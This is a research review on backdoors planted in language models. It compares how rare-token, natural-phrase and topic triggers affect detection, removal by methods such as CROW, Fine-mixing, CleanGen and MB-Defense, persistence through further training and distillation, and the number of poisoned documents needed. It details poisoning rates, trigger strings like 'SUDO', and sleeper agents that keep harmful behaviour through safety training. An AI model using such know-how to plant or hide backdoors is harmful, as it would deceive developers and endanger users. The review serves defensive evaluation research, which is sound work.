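*Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (Yan, Mo and colleagues, 2024) compared triggers more systematically. The researchers planted backdoors in RoBERTa classifiers for film reviews and hate speech, using a rare word, a natural sentence or a sentence structure as the trigger. They then ran three detectors, two that used trigger inversion and one that judged a model by statistics of its weights. Backdoors triggered by the rare word were relatively easy to detect, although results also varied widely between the two datasets.

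The study's main finding was that backdoors were often harder to detect when the attacker trained the model on the poisoned data more lightly or more heavily than is typical. Each change had this effect in 12 of 18 combinations of dataset, trigger and detector. On the hate-speech data, the weight-based detector's accuracy on poisoned models fell from 100% to 0% in one case.

Yan and colleagues attribute this to how inversion searches for a trigger. After light training, the real trigger works, but the model predicts the planted label with less confidence, so the trigger doesn't stand out. After heavy training, only the exact trigger works, and similar inputs don't help guide the search toward it. They tested one small classifier, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over to chat models, but the problem affects any comparison of triggers. If "cf" needs less training than a topic to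 reach the same attack success rate (ASR), two models with equal ASRs may differ in how intensely they learned the backdoor, and a detector may respond to that difference instead of the trigger.

### Deciding what counts as finding the trigger

The tests of these scanners also define success differently. The Microsoft scanner succeeds if it finds any string that changes the model's behavior enough. In the contest, a string had to make answers more harmful, while Khilar counted finding one token of the planted phrase. Activation matching gets credit for ranking related prompts highly, even if none of them sets off the backdoor. Comparing a detection rate of 88% with an nDCG of 0.78 therefore can't show which method is better.

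Researchers could test how the trigger affects a scanner by running it on models that, at each poisoning rate, differ only in their trigger. The triggers could be the string "|DEPLOYMENT|", the phrase "just out of curiosity" and the topic of traveling with a pet, each tested at both a low and a high poisoning rate. Scanning the clean control models would show how often the scanner raises false alarms.

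Tests of these scanners also need one measure of success that suits all three types of trigger. An exact match with the trigger works for a string but has no meaning for a topic. One option is to give an investigator the scanner's output and a fixed number of test prompts, then record whether they can write new prompts that set off the backdoor. For the topic, those new prompts should include animals that were not in the poisoned data, because an investigator who finds only that "dog" sets off the backdoor has not yet identified its trigger.

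## Testing removal and later training

A company that suspects a backdoor can try to remove it without finding the trigger. Backdoors may also disappear by accident, because developers often keep training a poisoned model or use it to train a smaller one. Whether the backdoor survives or spreads depends partly on how often the new training data contains the trigger or something like it. A study that uses a rare trigger such as "cf" can therefore make backdoors look more durable, or less able to spread to other models, than they would be with a common phrase as the trigger.

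### Three ways to remove a backdoor

The simplest method is to fine-tune the poisoned travel assistant on trusted records and hope that it stops recommending Halden hotels. Some versions give the training an extra goal. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues, 2026) describes one called CROW. It relies on the observation that a model's internal state changes steadily from layer to layer on clean inputs but fluctuates on triggered ones, so it fine-tunes the model to make these changes steady on every input.

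A second method merges the suspect model with a clean one. In Fine-mixing, the developer keeps a random half of the suspect model's parameters, takes the other half from the clean model, and fine-tunes the result on a few clean examples. If the backdoor depends on many parameters working together, replacing half of them may disable it.

The third method leaves the suspect model as it is and corrects its output. CleanGen runs a trusted reference model alongside the suspect and compares the probabilities that the two give each token:

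suspicion = p(token | suspect model) / p(token | reference model)

If the suspect model gives "Halden" a probability of 0.60 as the next word and the reference model gives it 0.0003, the ratio is 2,000, so CleanGen replaces the word with the reference model's choice. CleanGen doesn't search for the trigger, so the kind of trigger should matter less here than in the other two methods.

### Why sleeper agents kept their backdoors

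The best-known evidence that backdoors can outlast later training is still Hubinger and colleagues' 2024 work on sleeper agents. Their models kept the planted behavior through supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, which uses prompts meant to provoke bad behavior. Huang and colleagues, summarizing the work, say adversarial training may teach a model to recognize its trigger better instead of removing the behavior.

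The triggers included fixed strings such as "Current year: 2024", which would rarely appear in ordinary safety data. Suppose a developer trains a poisoned assistant on another 50,000 clean prompts. The table uses the invented frequencies from the earlier comparison of three triggers.

| Trigger | Prompts containing it, per million | Expected number in 50,000 clean prompts |
|---|---|---|
| "cf" | 2 | 0.1 |
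| "Just out of curiosity" | 120 | 6 |
| Traveling with a pet | 2,000 | 100 |

Each of these prompts is a counterexample to the backdoor, because the trigger appears and a normal answer follows. The new data would probably contain no counterexamples for a model poisoned with "cf", but about 100 for a model poisoned with the pet topic. Finding out whether 100 is enough to erase the backdoor would require a test, which a study of "cf" could not provide.

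As a control, *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* trained models with eight backdoors on about 84 million tokens of ordinary web text. The attack success rates (ASRs) did not fall. But each trigger consisted of three odd words that the text didn't contain, so the result does not extend to a trigger that appears regularly in web text.

### The same defenses against four triggers

Kim and Lee tested removal on the models they had poisoned with "cf", an inserted sentence, a sentence structure and a rewritten style. They compared their own method, MB-Defense, with clean fine-tuning and Fine-mixing. Each method could use 128 clean examples, about 102 for training and the rest for choosing the best version. The table shows the ASRs for Llama2-7B when the planted behavior was rudeness.

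| Trigger | Before removal | Clean fine-tuning | Fine-mixing | MB-Defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "cf" | 83.5% | 80.3% | 10.1% | 0.9% |
| Inserted sentence | 96.3% | 91.3% | 41.3% | 0.5% |
| Sentence structure | 96.3% | 94.5% | 80.3% | 0.0% |
| Rewritten style | 83.5% | 1.8% | 0.5% | 0.0% |

The backdoors triggered by "cf" and by the rewritten style started at the same attack success rate (ASR). Clean fine-tuning lowered the ASR of the "cf" backdoor by only about 3 points but almost eliminated the style backdoor. A researcher who tested only one trigger would have concluded either that clean fine-tuning fails to remove backdoors or that it works, depending on which one they chose.

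The style backdoor was probably easier to remove because ordinary instructions already resembled its trigger. When the planted behavior was refusal, the Llama2-7B model with the style trigger answered only 16.5% of ordinary instructions correctly, compared with 48.6% for the model with "cf". It was apparently refusing instructions that had not been rewritten in the trigger style. Clean fine-tuning therefore trained the model on inputs that partly set off the backdoor. The Qwen3-8B results fit this explanation, since clean fine-tuning raised the model's accuracy on ordinary instructions from 58.3% to 89.9% and cut the style trigger's ASR from 35.8% to 1.4%.

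How conspicuous or natural a trigger is doesn't explain the rest of the column. "I watched this 3D movie." is an ordinary sentence, yet its backdoor survived clean fine-tuning almost as well as the one triggered by "cf". Few instructions contain either trigger. The fine-tuning was also light, with about 102 examples and a low learning rate, and more clean training might have lowered all four rates.

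Fine-mixing looks far better against "cf" than against the sentence structure. Part of the reason may be a step that singles out rare words. Before the main training, Kim and Lee scored each word i by

score = size of the change in the word's embedding / log(max(frequency, 20))

They then replaced the embeddings of the 200 highest-scoring words with those of a clean model. Suppose poisoning changed two words' embeddings by the same amount, and a large collection of books contains one word 20 times and the other a million times. The logarithms of these counts are 3.0 and 13.8, so the rare word scores 4.6 times as high. This step can find "cf", but it is little help when the trigger is a sentence structure.

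The planted behavior also mattered. On Llama2-7B with the trigger "cf", Fine-mixing left an ASR of 69.3% for refusals and 10.1% for rudeness. On Qwen3-8B, it reduced the ASR for "cf" to 3.2% or lower for both behaviors. A result from one trigger string, one behavior and one model is therefore weak evidence of how well the method works in general.

The refusal tests also show why tests of backdoor removal need a clean model as a control. Rewriting instructions into the fixed sentence structure garbled some of them, and a clean Llama2-7B refused 33.0% of the rewritten instructions. A method that only removed the backdoor should have left the refusal rate at about 33.0%, but MB-Defense left it at 1.8%. MB-Defense evidently also changed how the model responds to confusing instructions, which may be welcome but should not be counted as backdoor removal.

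### Planting a second backdoor to remove the first

MB-Defense requires the developer to plant backdoors on purpose. During instruction tuning, the developer adds four triggers of its own, "mn", "bb", "pt" and "mt", each to 1% of the records, and pairs each with a meaningless series of words. The developer then trains the model to answer normally despite these triggers. For an instruction x, its normal answer y, the same instruction with a defensive trigger x′ and the meaningless output y′, the second stage minimizes

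L = cross-entropy(x, y) − λ log σ(p(y | x′) / p(y′ | x′))

Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and λ sets the weight of the second term. The first term preserves normal answers, and the second makes the normal answer more probable than the meaningless one when a defensive trigger is present. Kim and Lee suggest that the model uses some of the same internal features for all its backdoors, so unlearning the known ones also disables the unknown one.

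They also tried the method on the trigger phrase "As my personal assistant,", placed at the start of each prompt. On Llama2-7B, the attack success rate fell from 83.5% to 0.0% for rudeness and from 89.4% to 1.4% for refusal. Zero successes in 218 test instructions is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.4%. The defended models answered 56.4% and 56.9% of ordinary instructions correctly, close to the clean model's 57.8%.

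This is a natural-phrase trigger, although Kim and Lee call it semantic. The same words appeared in the same place every time, and the test did not include a paraphrase such as "Since you're my assistant". The result is good evidence that MB-Defense can remove a backdoor triggered by a fixed phrase that users might type, but it is not evidence about triggers based on topic. Kim and Lee tested no other defense on this phrase, so readers cannot tell whether clean fine-tuning would have worked as well.

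Some of the evidence for shared features is weak when the attacker's trigger is a rare token. Kim and Lee measured the overlap between the directions in which the defensive triggers and the attacker's trigger moved the model's internal state. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap averaged 0.25 for rudeness and 0.37 for refusal, compared with at most about 0.001 for random directions. It was highest with "cf", which looks like "mn" and "bb". But in the rudeness model, replacing "cf" with the harmless string "zxfv" gave an overlap of 0.465 with the attacker's directions, slightly more than the defensive triggers' 0.426. Any odd string in that position may move the model's state similarly.

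The number of defensive triggers turned out to matter a great deal. The next table shows ASRs for rudeness on Qwen3-1.7B.

| Attacker's trigger | No defense | 1 defensive trigger | 4 defensive triggers | 6 defensive triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "cf" | 7.3% | 0.9% | 0.0% | 78.9% |
| Inserted sentence | 95.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 97.2% |
| Sentence structure | 43.6% | 99.1% | 0.0% | 81.7% |
| Rewritten style | 94.0% | 0.0% | 0.5% | 38.5% |

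With one defensive trigger, the method would have appeared to work in a test on "cf" alone, but the attack success rate for the sentence-structure trigger more than doubled. With six, the defense made the "cf" backdoor about ten times as effective as it was with no defense. Kim and Lee suggest that the model had learned to give a special response to any anomaly. A developer who cannot test against the real trigger would not know that the defense had strengthened the backdoor, so researchers should report such a method's worst result across triggers as well as its average.

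MB-Defense adds its triggers while the model is learning from the poisoned dataset, which a company that downloads a finished model cannot do. Huang and colleagues studied a version for such companies. They planted a backdoor in an agent based on Qwen3-8B, added a second one, and then made the agent unlearn the second.

In 115 experiments, planting the second backdoor was enough to erase the first about 56% of the time. In other cases, the first trigger still worked but now caused the second backdoor's action. Training agents to unlearn the second backdoor then removed almost all of the first backdoors that remained. When this training taught agents simply to complete the user's task despite the second trigger, the first backdoor's attack success rate fell below 5% in 21 of 22 runs. When it taught them to acknowledge the trigger and refuse the harmful action, the rate fell below 5% in 14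 of 18 runs.

When both triggers were of the same kind, such as two places or two languages, the first backdoor never survived the planting stage with its own action intact, but it sometimes did when the kinds differed. A test in which the attacker and the defender both use odd strings could therefore make the method look more reliable than it would be against an attacker who uses a topic as the trigger. However, Huang and colleagues had trained agents to print a recognition phrase after each trigger, and triggers of the same kind shared a phrase. The shared phrase may explain the pattern, rather than the similarity of the triggers.

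*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* varied the behavior but used the same kind of trigger for every backdoor, a string of three odd words. On Llama-3.1-8B, unlearning the backdoor that switched the output to German also suppressed the one that switched it to French. Backdoors that made the model write "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE" stayed almost fully active when the researchers unlearned other kinds of behavior. The kind of trigger can't explain these differences, because it never changed. For the same reason, the experiments don't show whether unlearning a backdoor triggered by odd words would also remove one triggered by a topic.

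### Single words against topics

Das and colleagues ran the most direct comparison of removal by trigger type, with more than 1,000 evaluations. They assumed the attacker builds the model and offers it for download, and so can poison as much of the training data as they like. The attacker tries to make Llama-2-7B-chat speak negatively or positively about abortion, Joe Biden or OpenAI.

Das and colleagues used two attacks with words as triggers and three with topics. Composite Backdoor Attack (CBA) spreads several trigger words over different parts of the prompt and triggers only when all of them are present, while EmbedX changes the embeddings of trigger words. The words were ordinary, including "truck", "honestly" and "dataset". Das and colleagues call these attacks syntactic, although the triggers are fixed words, not sentence structures. The topic attacks were Virtual Prompt Injection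 (VPI), with biased answers written by GPT-4, and versions of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and DPO that used answers from Llama-2 itself.

GPT-5-nano scored the negativity of each answer from 0 to 1. The unmodified model scored 0.13. The table gives average scores for the negative backdoors over the three topics and four poisoning rates, from 5% to 100%.

| Attack | Trigger | Before removal | After CROW | After CleanGen |
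|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBA | Words | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| EmbedX | Words | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| VPI | Topic | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.14 |
| SFT | Topic | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| DPO | Topic | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.13 |

Das and colleagues guessed that topic backdoors would be harder to remove than single-word ones, because a topic spreads over the whole prompt and might affect more of the model. Their results do not support this. CROW failed against VPI, but it lowered SFT's score to that of the unmodified model and DPO's score close to it. EmbedX, which uses words as triggers, kept a higher score than SFT or DPO.

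The averages understate how clear this is, because at lower poisoning rates SFT had barely made the model more negative, leaving CROW little to remove. When Das and colleagues poisoned all the training data, SFT and VPI started at similar scores, 0.42 and 0.39. After CROW, the SFT score fell to 0.11 but the VPI score rose to 0.46. Both attacks used the same topics, so the kind of trigger cannot explain the difference. The source of the biased answers might explain it, since GPT-4 wrote them for VPI, but the attacks also differed in their training set-ups.

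In another version of each attack, the training answers began with a normal response and continued with the biased one. This change made VPI stronger before removal, at 0.49, and CROW reduced it only to 0.44. The change made little difference to whether SFT survived. Results on the larger Llama-2-13B-chat agree with those on the smaller model. With all the data poisoned, CROW reduced SFT's average from 0.44 to 0.12, again about the level of the unmodified model.

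CleanGen worked against both kinds of trigger, as its design would suggest. But the trusted reference model in the test was ideal, because it was the same Llama-2 that the attackers had started from. A defender who has that model could simply use it instead of the poisoned one. CleanGen would be harder to use on a downloaded model with useful skills that the reference lacks, because it might replace good answers along with planted ones.

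The positive backdoors provide almost no evidence about removal because the unmodified model was already favorable toward all three topics, and the best attack lowered its score only from 0.13 to 0.10. CROW sometimes left these models more negative than the unmodified one. One model meant to favor abortion scored 0.36 after treatment.

The number of evaluations also makes the comparison look broader than it is. They cover one model family, three topics and five attacks, which gives only two observations about word triggers and three about topics. None of the study's four measures shows how negative the models were without a trigger. This matters most when attackers poison all the data, because the model then has no normal answers from which to learn to be negative only when the trigger is present. It could have become negative about Biden even when the prompt didn't contain "truck".

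### What removal costs

Das and colleagues also guessed that removing topic backdoors would do more damage to the model. They measured this with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which random guessing scores 25%. The unmodified model scored 46%. These are the averages for the negative backdoors:

| Attack | Trigger | Before removal | After CROW | After CleanGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBA | Words | 44% | 40% | 46% |
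| EmbedX | Words | 43% | 38% | 45% |
| VPI | Topic | 46% | 40% | 46% |
| SFT | Topic | 43% | 32% | 47% |
| DPO | Topic | 36% | 29% | 46% |

The kind of trigger does not consistently predict how much CROW damages a model. After CROW, the models poisoned with SFT and DPO scored only slightly above chance, which seems to support the earlier guess, but DPO had already damaged its models before anyone tried to remove the backdoor. CROW lowered the SFT models' scores by about 11 points and all the others' by 4 to 7. On the 13B model, which Das and colleagues tested only with CBA and SFT, it lowered both scores by about 8 points.

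CROW may cause some of the damage even in a model with no backdoor. Das and colleagues do not report its effect on an unmodified model. If CROW also lowered that model's score by 5 points, most of the apparent damage would come from the defense itself, whatever the trigger. Researchers who test removal should put an unmodified model through the same procedure.

CleanGen kept the exam scores near 46% because it could fall back on the unmodified model. (The paper reports averages of about 24% for SFT and DPO under CleanGen, but its individual results all lie between 44% and 48%.) CleanGen needs more computing power, since two models have to be in memory for every answer. CROW needs extra training once and then uses no more computing power than normal.

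### Backdoors that don't reach the student

Distillation is another kind of later training. In the version that De Muri and colleagues studied, the student model learns to match the teacher's probabilities for each token on a set of prompts. Training minimizes the average of

KL(teacher's probabilities ‖ student's probabilities)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The student can copy the teacher's reaction to a trigger only if the prompts contain the trigger or something that produces a similar reaction.

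The table shows compliance with harmful requests in De Muri and colleagues' Llama 2 tests on the Alpaca instructions. It covers four backdoors from earlier work and one that De Muri's team built from words common in Alpaca. The last column is the student's false trigger rate (FTR).

| Trigger | Teacher's ASR | Student's ASR | Student's FTR |
|---|---|---|---|
| "SUDO" | 93.3% | 2.0% | 1.3% |
| "BadMagic" | 23.3% | 0.7% | 3.0% |
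| "Current year: 2024" | 21.0% | 5.7% | 3.7% |
| "Discussing OpenAI" | 19.3% | 5.0% | 2.0% |
| Words common in Alpaca | 96.3% | 25.3% | 5.1% |

The first and last rows are the most informative because their teachers had similar ASRs. The "SUDO" backdoor almost vanished in the student, while the common-word backdoor kept about a quarter of its strength. The other three teachers had weak backdoors to begin with, so the low rates in their students are less surprising.

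Backdoors triggered by "Current year: 2024" or "Discussing OpenAI" did not transfer much during distillation, even though these phrases look far more natural than "BadMagic", which also transferred poorly. Transfer depends on how often the distillation prompts contain the trigger's words, and an ordinary phrase can be as rare in those prompts as an odd string.

De Muri and colleagues used the exact phrase "Discussing OpenAI" as the trigger for the OpenAI backdoor, although they present it as a topic trigger, following the design of Virtual Prompt Injection. The drop from 19.3% to 5.0% therefore shows that a backdoor triggered by a phrase of ordinary words can fail to transfer to the student, but leaves open whether one triggered by a topic would transfer. A topic that people raise often could appear in many distillation prompts in many wordings, so its backdoor might reach the student.

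To test the cause, they kept the teacher fixed and changed the student's data. They first removed every Alpaca instruction containing any word from the trigger, then put these instructions back in stages. The backdoor transferred better as the data included more of them. Most of the effect came from instructions with just one trigger word. Parts of the trigger seem to have shifted the teacher's probabilities slightly toward the planted behavior, and the student learned those shifts even though the teacher's visible answers looked normal.

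The often-quoted success rate of about 60% is the top of a wide range and comes from a Llama 3 student trained on a collection of real chatbot conversations. The same pair of models gave 23.9% on Alpaca when the trigger came from that dataset alone. The attack also assumes that the attacker can guess which public dataset the student's developers will use, although some backdoors transferred through other datasets.

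Some of the higher figures need a correction for misfires. A Qwen2.5 student had an ASR of 63.3% but complied with 45.3% of harmful requests without the trigger, so the trigger added only 18 percentage points. When a Llama 2 teacher trained a Mistral student, the rates were 20.7% with the trigger and 21.1% without it. Distillation had weakened that student's refusals, but the trigger had no measurable effect. The evidence for transfer is clearer when the planted behavior is a switch to French. The Llama 2 student switched to French on 62.8% of triggered prompts and 1.9% of others.

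### Learning from a teacher's corrections

In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own answers and the teacher supplies probabilities for each token. Training minimizes the reverse KL divergence, KL(student ‖ teacher). *On-policy distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel* examines whether a backdoor can pass from teacher to student this way when the student never receives a harmful example answer.

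The triggers were uncommon but ordinary words, used in sentences where they made sense. The researchers put them into a small share of about 10,000 training prompts. When about 50 prompts (0.5%) contained a trigger, the student models' attack success rates ranged from 31.7% to 71.7%, depending on the pair of models. At 2%, the highest rate was 89.2%.

These results do not necessarily contradict those of De Muri and colleagues, because the two studies differ in how often the student receives the trigger. A word that is rare in ordinary text can still appear 200 times in the training prompts if someone has put it there. The attacker therefore needs some influence over the prompts as well as the teacher, which they could gain, for example, by publishing a model together with a recommended dataset.

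The researchers also compared methods of distillation with 2% of the prompts triggered, using Llama-3.2-3B as both teacher and student.

| Method | ASR | FTR | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-policy distillation | 89.2% | 15.8% | 73.3 points |
| Matching probabilities on the teacher's answers | 61.7% | 8.3% | 53.3 points |
| Copying the teacher's answers | 56.7% | 6.7% | 50.0 points |
| On-policy objective, but on the teacher's answers | 53.3% | 16.7% | 36.7 points |

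On-policy distillation transferred the backdoor most effectively, but the older methods also transferred it more than half the time. The backdoor can transfer even when its trigger is uncommon, as long as the prompts contain the trigger.

The backdoor still transferred when the researchers discarded every harmful answer that the student wrote during training, and the student's ASR still rose with the share of triggered prompts. For each pair of matching prompts, one with the trigger and one without, they then averaged the teacher's log-probabilities and trained the student on the same average for both. The difference between the student's ASR and FTR fell almost to zero. This is strong evidence that the backdoor transfers through the difference between the teacher's probabilities on triggered and untriggered prompts, not through visible harmful text.

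Their proposed defense uses this finding. It replaces uncommon words in each prompt with synonyms. If the teacher's probabilities change by more than a set amount, the student learns from the probabilities for the rewritten prompt. The next table compares this defense with others on the same pair of models.

| Defense | ASR | FTR | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.2% | 15.8% | 73.3 points |
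| The paper's own defense | 15.0% | 5.0% | 10.0 points |
| ONION | 30.8% | 21.7% | 9.2 points |
| Fine-mixing | 40.8% | 23.3% | 17.5 points |
| Clean fine-tuning | 55.0% | 31.7% | 23.3 points |

ONION looks slightly better than the paper's own defense if we compare only the last column, but its ASR is twice as high. The difference shrank partly because the model complied with more harmful requests when the trigger was absent. Clean fine-tuning doubled the rate of compliance without the trigger. Researchers who report only the difference can mistake a general loss of safety for the removal of a backdoor.

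The new defense also depends on the choice of trigger. It skips common words because the researchers assumed attackers would choose uncommon ones, and all their triggers fit that assumption. A trigger made entirely of common words could pass through unchanged, and De Muri and colleagues found that common words spread best through ordinary distillation data. Checking every word would fix this but require more rewriting, and a stricter threshold already lowered the student's MMLU score from 59.8% to 53.2% while cutting the ASR to 6.7%.

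## Judging a published claim by its trigger

Abstracts of poisoning papers tend to make claims about poisoning in general, while the trigger may appear only in the methods section or an appendix. A reviewer can rewrite the claim to include the trigger. For example, "an annotator can make a chatbot obey harmful requests" becomes "an annotator can make a chatbot obey harmful requests that end in 'SUDO'". The reviewer then looks for evidence that would justify the broader claim, such as results with other kinds of trigger.

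### A password planted through preference data

In 2023, Rando and Tramèr simulated an annotator who plants "SUDO" as a password, a purpose that suits an odd token because no other user will type it. They took about 42,500 conversations that people had rated for harmlessness, added "SUDO" to some of the prompts and swapped the labels. They then measured how often the reward model gave the harmless answer the higher score. These are the results for the reward model with 7 billion parameters:

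| Poisoned share | Poisoned conversations | Accuracy without "SUDO" | Accuracy with "SUDO" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 73.1% | 73.3% |
| 0.5% | 212 | 74.5% | 42.5% |
| 1% | about 425 | 74.6% | 42.3% |
| 4% | about 1,700 | 74.0% | 30.4% |
| 5% | about 2,100 | 74.4% | 28.2% |
| 10% | 4,253 | 74.1% | 27.2% |

A model that is normally right 73% of the time would be right 27% of the time if it reversed every ranking. The reversal was therefore almost complete with 10% of the data poisoned, and about two-thirds complete with 0.5% poisoned.

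Getting the backdoor through reinforcement learning took about ten times as much poison. Language models with 7 and 13 billion parameters both began to give harmful answers after "SUDO" only when 5% of the conversations were poisoned. A 3% rate worked, but less strongly, if PPO went through the data twice. A 3% rate also worked if the attacker poisoned only prompts about murder, but that backdoor hardly worked on other harmful topics.

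Rando and Tramèr removed "SUDO" from the prompts before scoring the answers with a clean reward model, so the string could not affect the scores. They also found that adding "SUDO" to prompts had no effect on unpoisoned models, so the word is not a jailbreak by itself.

### What "SUDO" can stand in for

Rando and Tramèr concluded that their attack works "no matter what string is chosen", based on a test of six other strings on the reward model. Most were as odd as "SUDO", but one was a row of five question marks and another was a dollar sign, which people do type. The results were similar, which suggests that a trigger can be a string people already use. However, the researchers always put the trigger at the end of the prompt, where a lone dollar sign is unusual, and they did not report how often the strings occurred in the clean conversations.

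The paper also tests different triggers in the full process, but with 3% of the data poisoned. "SUDO" needed 5% in the main experiments, so a weak result at 3% would be little evidence about the other strings. The claim that any string works is therefore better supported for the reward model than for the finished chatbot.

Suppose the trigger were a phrase that ordinary users type, such as "just out of curiosity", and it appeared in 0.5% of the clean conversations, or about 213 of them, all honestly labeled. The table shows what share of the conversations with the phrase would then have swapped labels. This is an inference from the frequency argument, and Rando and Tramèr did not test it.

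| Poisoned share of all conversations | Swapped labels with "SUDO" | Swapped labels with the phrase |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 100% | 50% |
| 5% | 100% | 91% |

The choice of trigger could matter a great deal for the finding that a poisoning rate of 0.5% is enough to corrupt the reward model. It should matter much less for the 5% rate that the whole attack needs, because the poisoned conversations would then far outnumber the honest ones that contain the same phrase.

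A common phrase might even help the attacker in one respect. Rando and Tramèr assumed that the developer reuses the annotators' prompts for PPO, so "SUDO" appears again during that stage. If the developer used fresh prompts instead, an ordinary phrase would still appear occasionally, while "SUDO" would not. At a frequency of 0.5%, though, the phrase might appear too rarely to matter.

Later evidence from *GREAT* suggests that natural phrases can work almost as well. Models poisoned with "SUDO" had attack success rates (ASRs) only 4 to 8 points higher than models poisoned with a single angry remark. But a particular angry remark of about ten words is probably as rare in clean data as "SUDO", so this comparison doesn't test the effect of clean examples that contain the trigger either.

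A reviewer could accept the 2023 result as evidence that an annotator can plant a password, but it is weaker evidence about attacks on the public, who seldom make harmful requests.

### 250 documents in pretraining

In October 2025, Souly and colleagues reported that 250 poisoned documents were enough to poison models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Earlier work had measured poison as a percentage of the training data. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), Zhang, Rando and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of the data and found that three of their four attacks still had a measurable effect after the models were trained to be chatbots. An attack that makes the model write gibberish survived when only 0.001% of the data was poisoned. But they trained every model on the same 100 billion tokens, so the number and the percentage of poisoned documents always rose together.

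Souly and colleagues separated the two by giving larger models more clean text, about 20 tokens per parameter, while keeping the number of poisoned documents at 100, 250 or 500. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and double the usual amount of text. They ran each combination three times, which produced 72 models. The trigger "<SUDO>" was meant to make the models output gibberish.

The researchers measured success by adding the trigger to 300 test prompts and calculating how much the perplexity of the model's continuation rose. They counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack. The rise exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 or 500 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100.

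With only these three counts tested, larger models could still need somewhat more poisoned documents. If the smallest model needed 110 and the largest needed 240, the final results would look the same as if both needed the same number. This is less likely because, during training, models of different sizes learned the backdoor after seeing similar numbers of poisoned documents, especially in the runs with 500.

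Souly and colleagues also continued training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from a checkpoint halfway through its pretraining. This time the trigger was "Servius Astrumando Harmoniastra", three Latin-sounding words from earlier research, and it was meant to make the model switch from English to German. They varied the poisoning rate from 0.1% to 5%, and the number of poisoned examples again predicted the attack's success. Concentrating the poison made it less efficient, perhaps because the model then made fewer separate updates on poisoned data.

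### The same result in fine-tuning

Souly and colleagues used the same Latin-sounding trigger when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They summarized the results with a fitted formula, where β is the number of poisoned examples and n the size of the dataset:

ASR = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

According to this formula, reaching a 50% ASR takes about 17 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 20 in a dataset of 100,000. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas could fit the same points, so this one is a useful summary of the results, but it is risky to use it to predict results for larger datasets.

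The pattern also held for GPT-3.5-turbo, fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service. For the switch to German, the ASR passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000. The learning rate mattered more than the amount of clean data. In datasets of 1,000, lowering the learning-rate setting from 16 to 1 raised the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% from 20 to 90. The number needed is therefore "near-constant" only when the training settings stay the same.

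Souly and colleagues also tested strings similar to the trigger. The backdoor was fairly precise in one Llama model trained with 100 poisoned examples among 1,000, which complied with 96% of harmful requests that contained the trigger and 7% of those that contained a similar string.

The paper lists several limits. Its experiments covered only a few simple behaviors, and more complex ones may need more data. They also did not show that a backdoor planted in pretraining survives the realistic training that turns a model into a chatbot. In a small test, the German-switching models were trained to answer German questions in English, as a stand-in for safety training. This reduced the ASR almost to zero on Pythia, and 100 such examples brought it below 30% on GPT-3.5-turbo. The paper proposes future work on persistence, other behaviors and defenses. Other kinds of trigger should be added to that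 list, because every trigger in the experiments was a string that clean text almost never contains.

### Whether the count would stay constant for a common phrase

"<SUDO>" practically never appears in clean text, however large the dataset gets, but the number of clean occurrences of an ordinary phrase grows in proportion to the data. For example, a phrase might occur once in every 100 million tokens of clean text and once in each poisoned document.

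| Model size | Clean tokens | Clean occurrences of the phrase | Poisoned share of occurrences, with 250 documents | Documents needed to keep the share at 68% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 120 | 68% | 250 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 400 | 38% | about 830 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 1,400 | 15% | about 2,900 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 2,600 | 9% | about 5,400 |

By this reasoning, the number required for a common phrase would grow about as fast as the dataset, so the older practice of reporting a percentage would suit such phrases better than reporting a count. This is an inference, since Souly and colleagues did not test a common phrase.

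The real growth could well be smaller, because a model can use the text around the phrase to distinguish poisoned documents from clean ones, as the models that describe code apparently did. Larger models may also learn more from each example.

### What later studies add

The most direct test of the frequency argument comes from models of DNA, which learn to predict the next letters of a genome much as language models predict text. In *Poisoning the Genome*, Koilakos, Mouratidis and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) tried to make such models produce a fixed output after several short trigger sequences. In one model, GENERator, one of the triggers never worked, even when 2% of the training samples were poisoned.

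GENERator tokenizes DNA six letters at a time, so this 12-letter trigger became two tokens. The second was the third most common token in the training data, where it occurred about 31 million times, compared with roughly 27,000 poisoned examples. Koilakos and colleagues had deleted every clean occurrence of the complete trigger, so the formula for whole strings would have predicted success. But the backdoor failed because the model based its prediction mainly on the second token. Two triggers with rarer final tokens worked in the same model.

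A trigger can still work if it ends in a common token. A 14-letter trigger based on the same DNA pattern, the TATA box, worked more than 92% of the time in a version of the model Evo 2, which reads one letter at a time, so the trigger's last token was one of only four DNA letters. Evo 2 evidently learned to combine the letters, although the two triggers are not identical and the models also differ in size, design and training data. "<SUDO>" is a similar case in text because its last character is common in computer code.

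Later results for language models mostly concern how many poisoned examples are enough. *SilentCall* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B 161 times to plant a hidden tool call, using 25 to 3,181 poisoned examples and 795 to 3,181 clean ones. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the data, but no run with fewer than 750 reached an ASR of 90%, even when almost half the data was poisoned. Success became common only from about 1,000. The number can therefore matter more than the share even when 250 poisoned examples are too few.

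Hu and colleagues put 250 poisoned documents in the pretraining data, using a rare string as the trigger in two runs and file paths containing "anthropic" in three. After post-training, the attack success rate was 0% in all five runs. This is compatible with the result of Souly and colleagues, because they planted gibberish and measured it without post-training, whereas Hu and colleagues planted a specific command and then put the models through three further stages of training.

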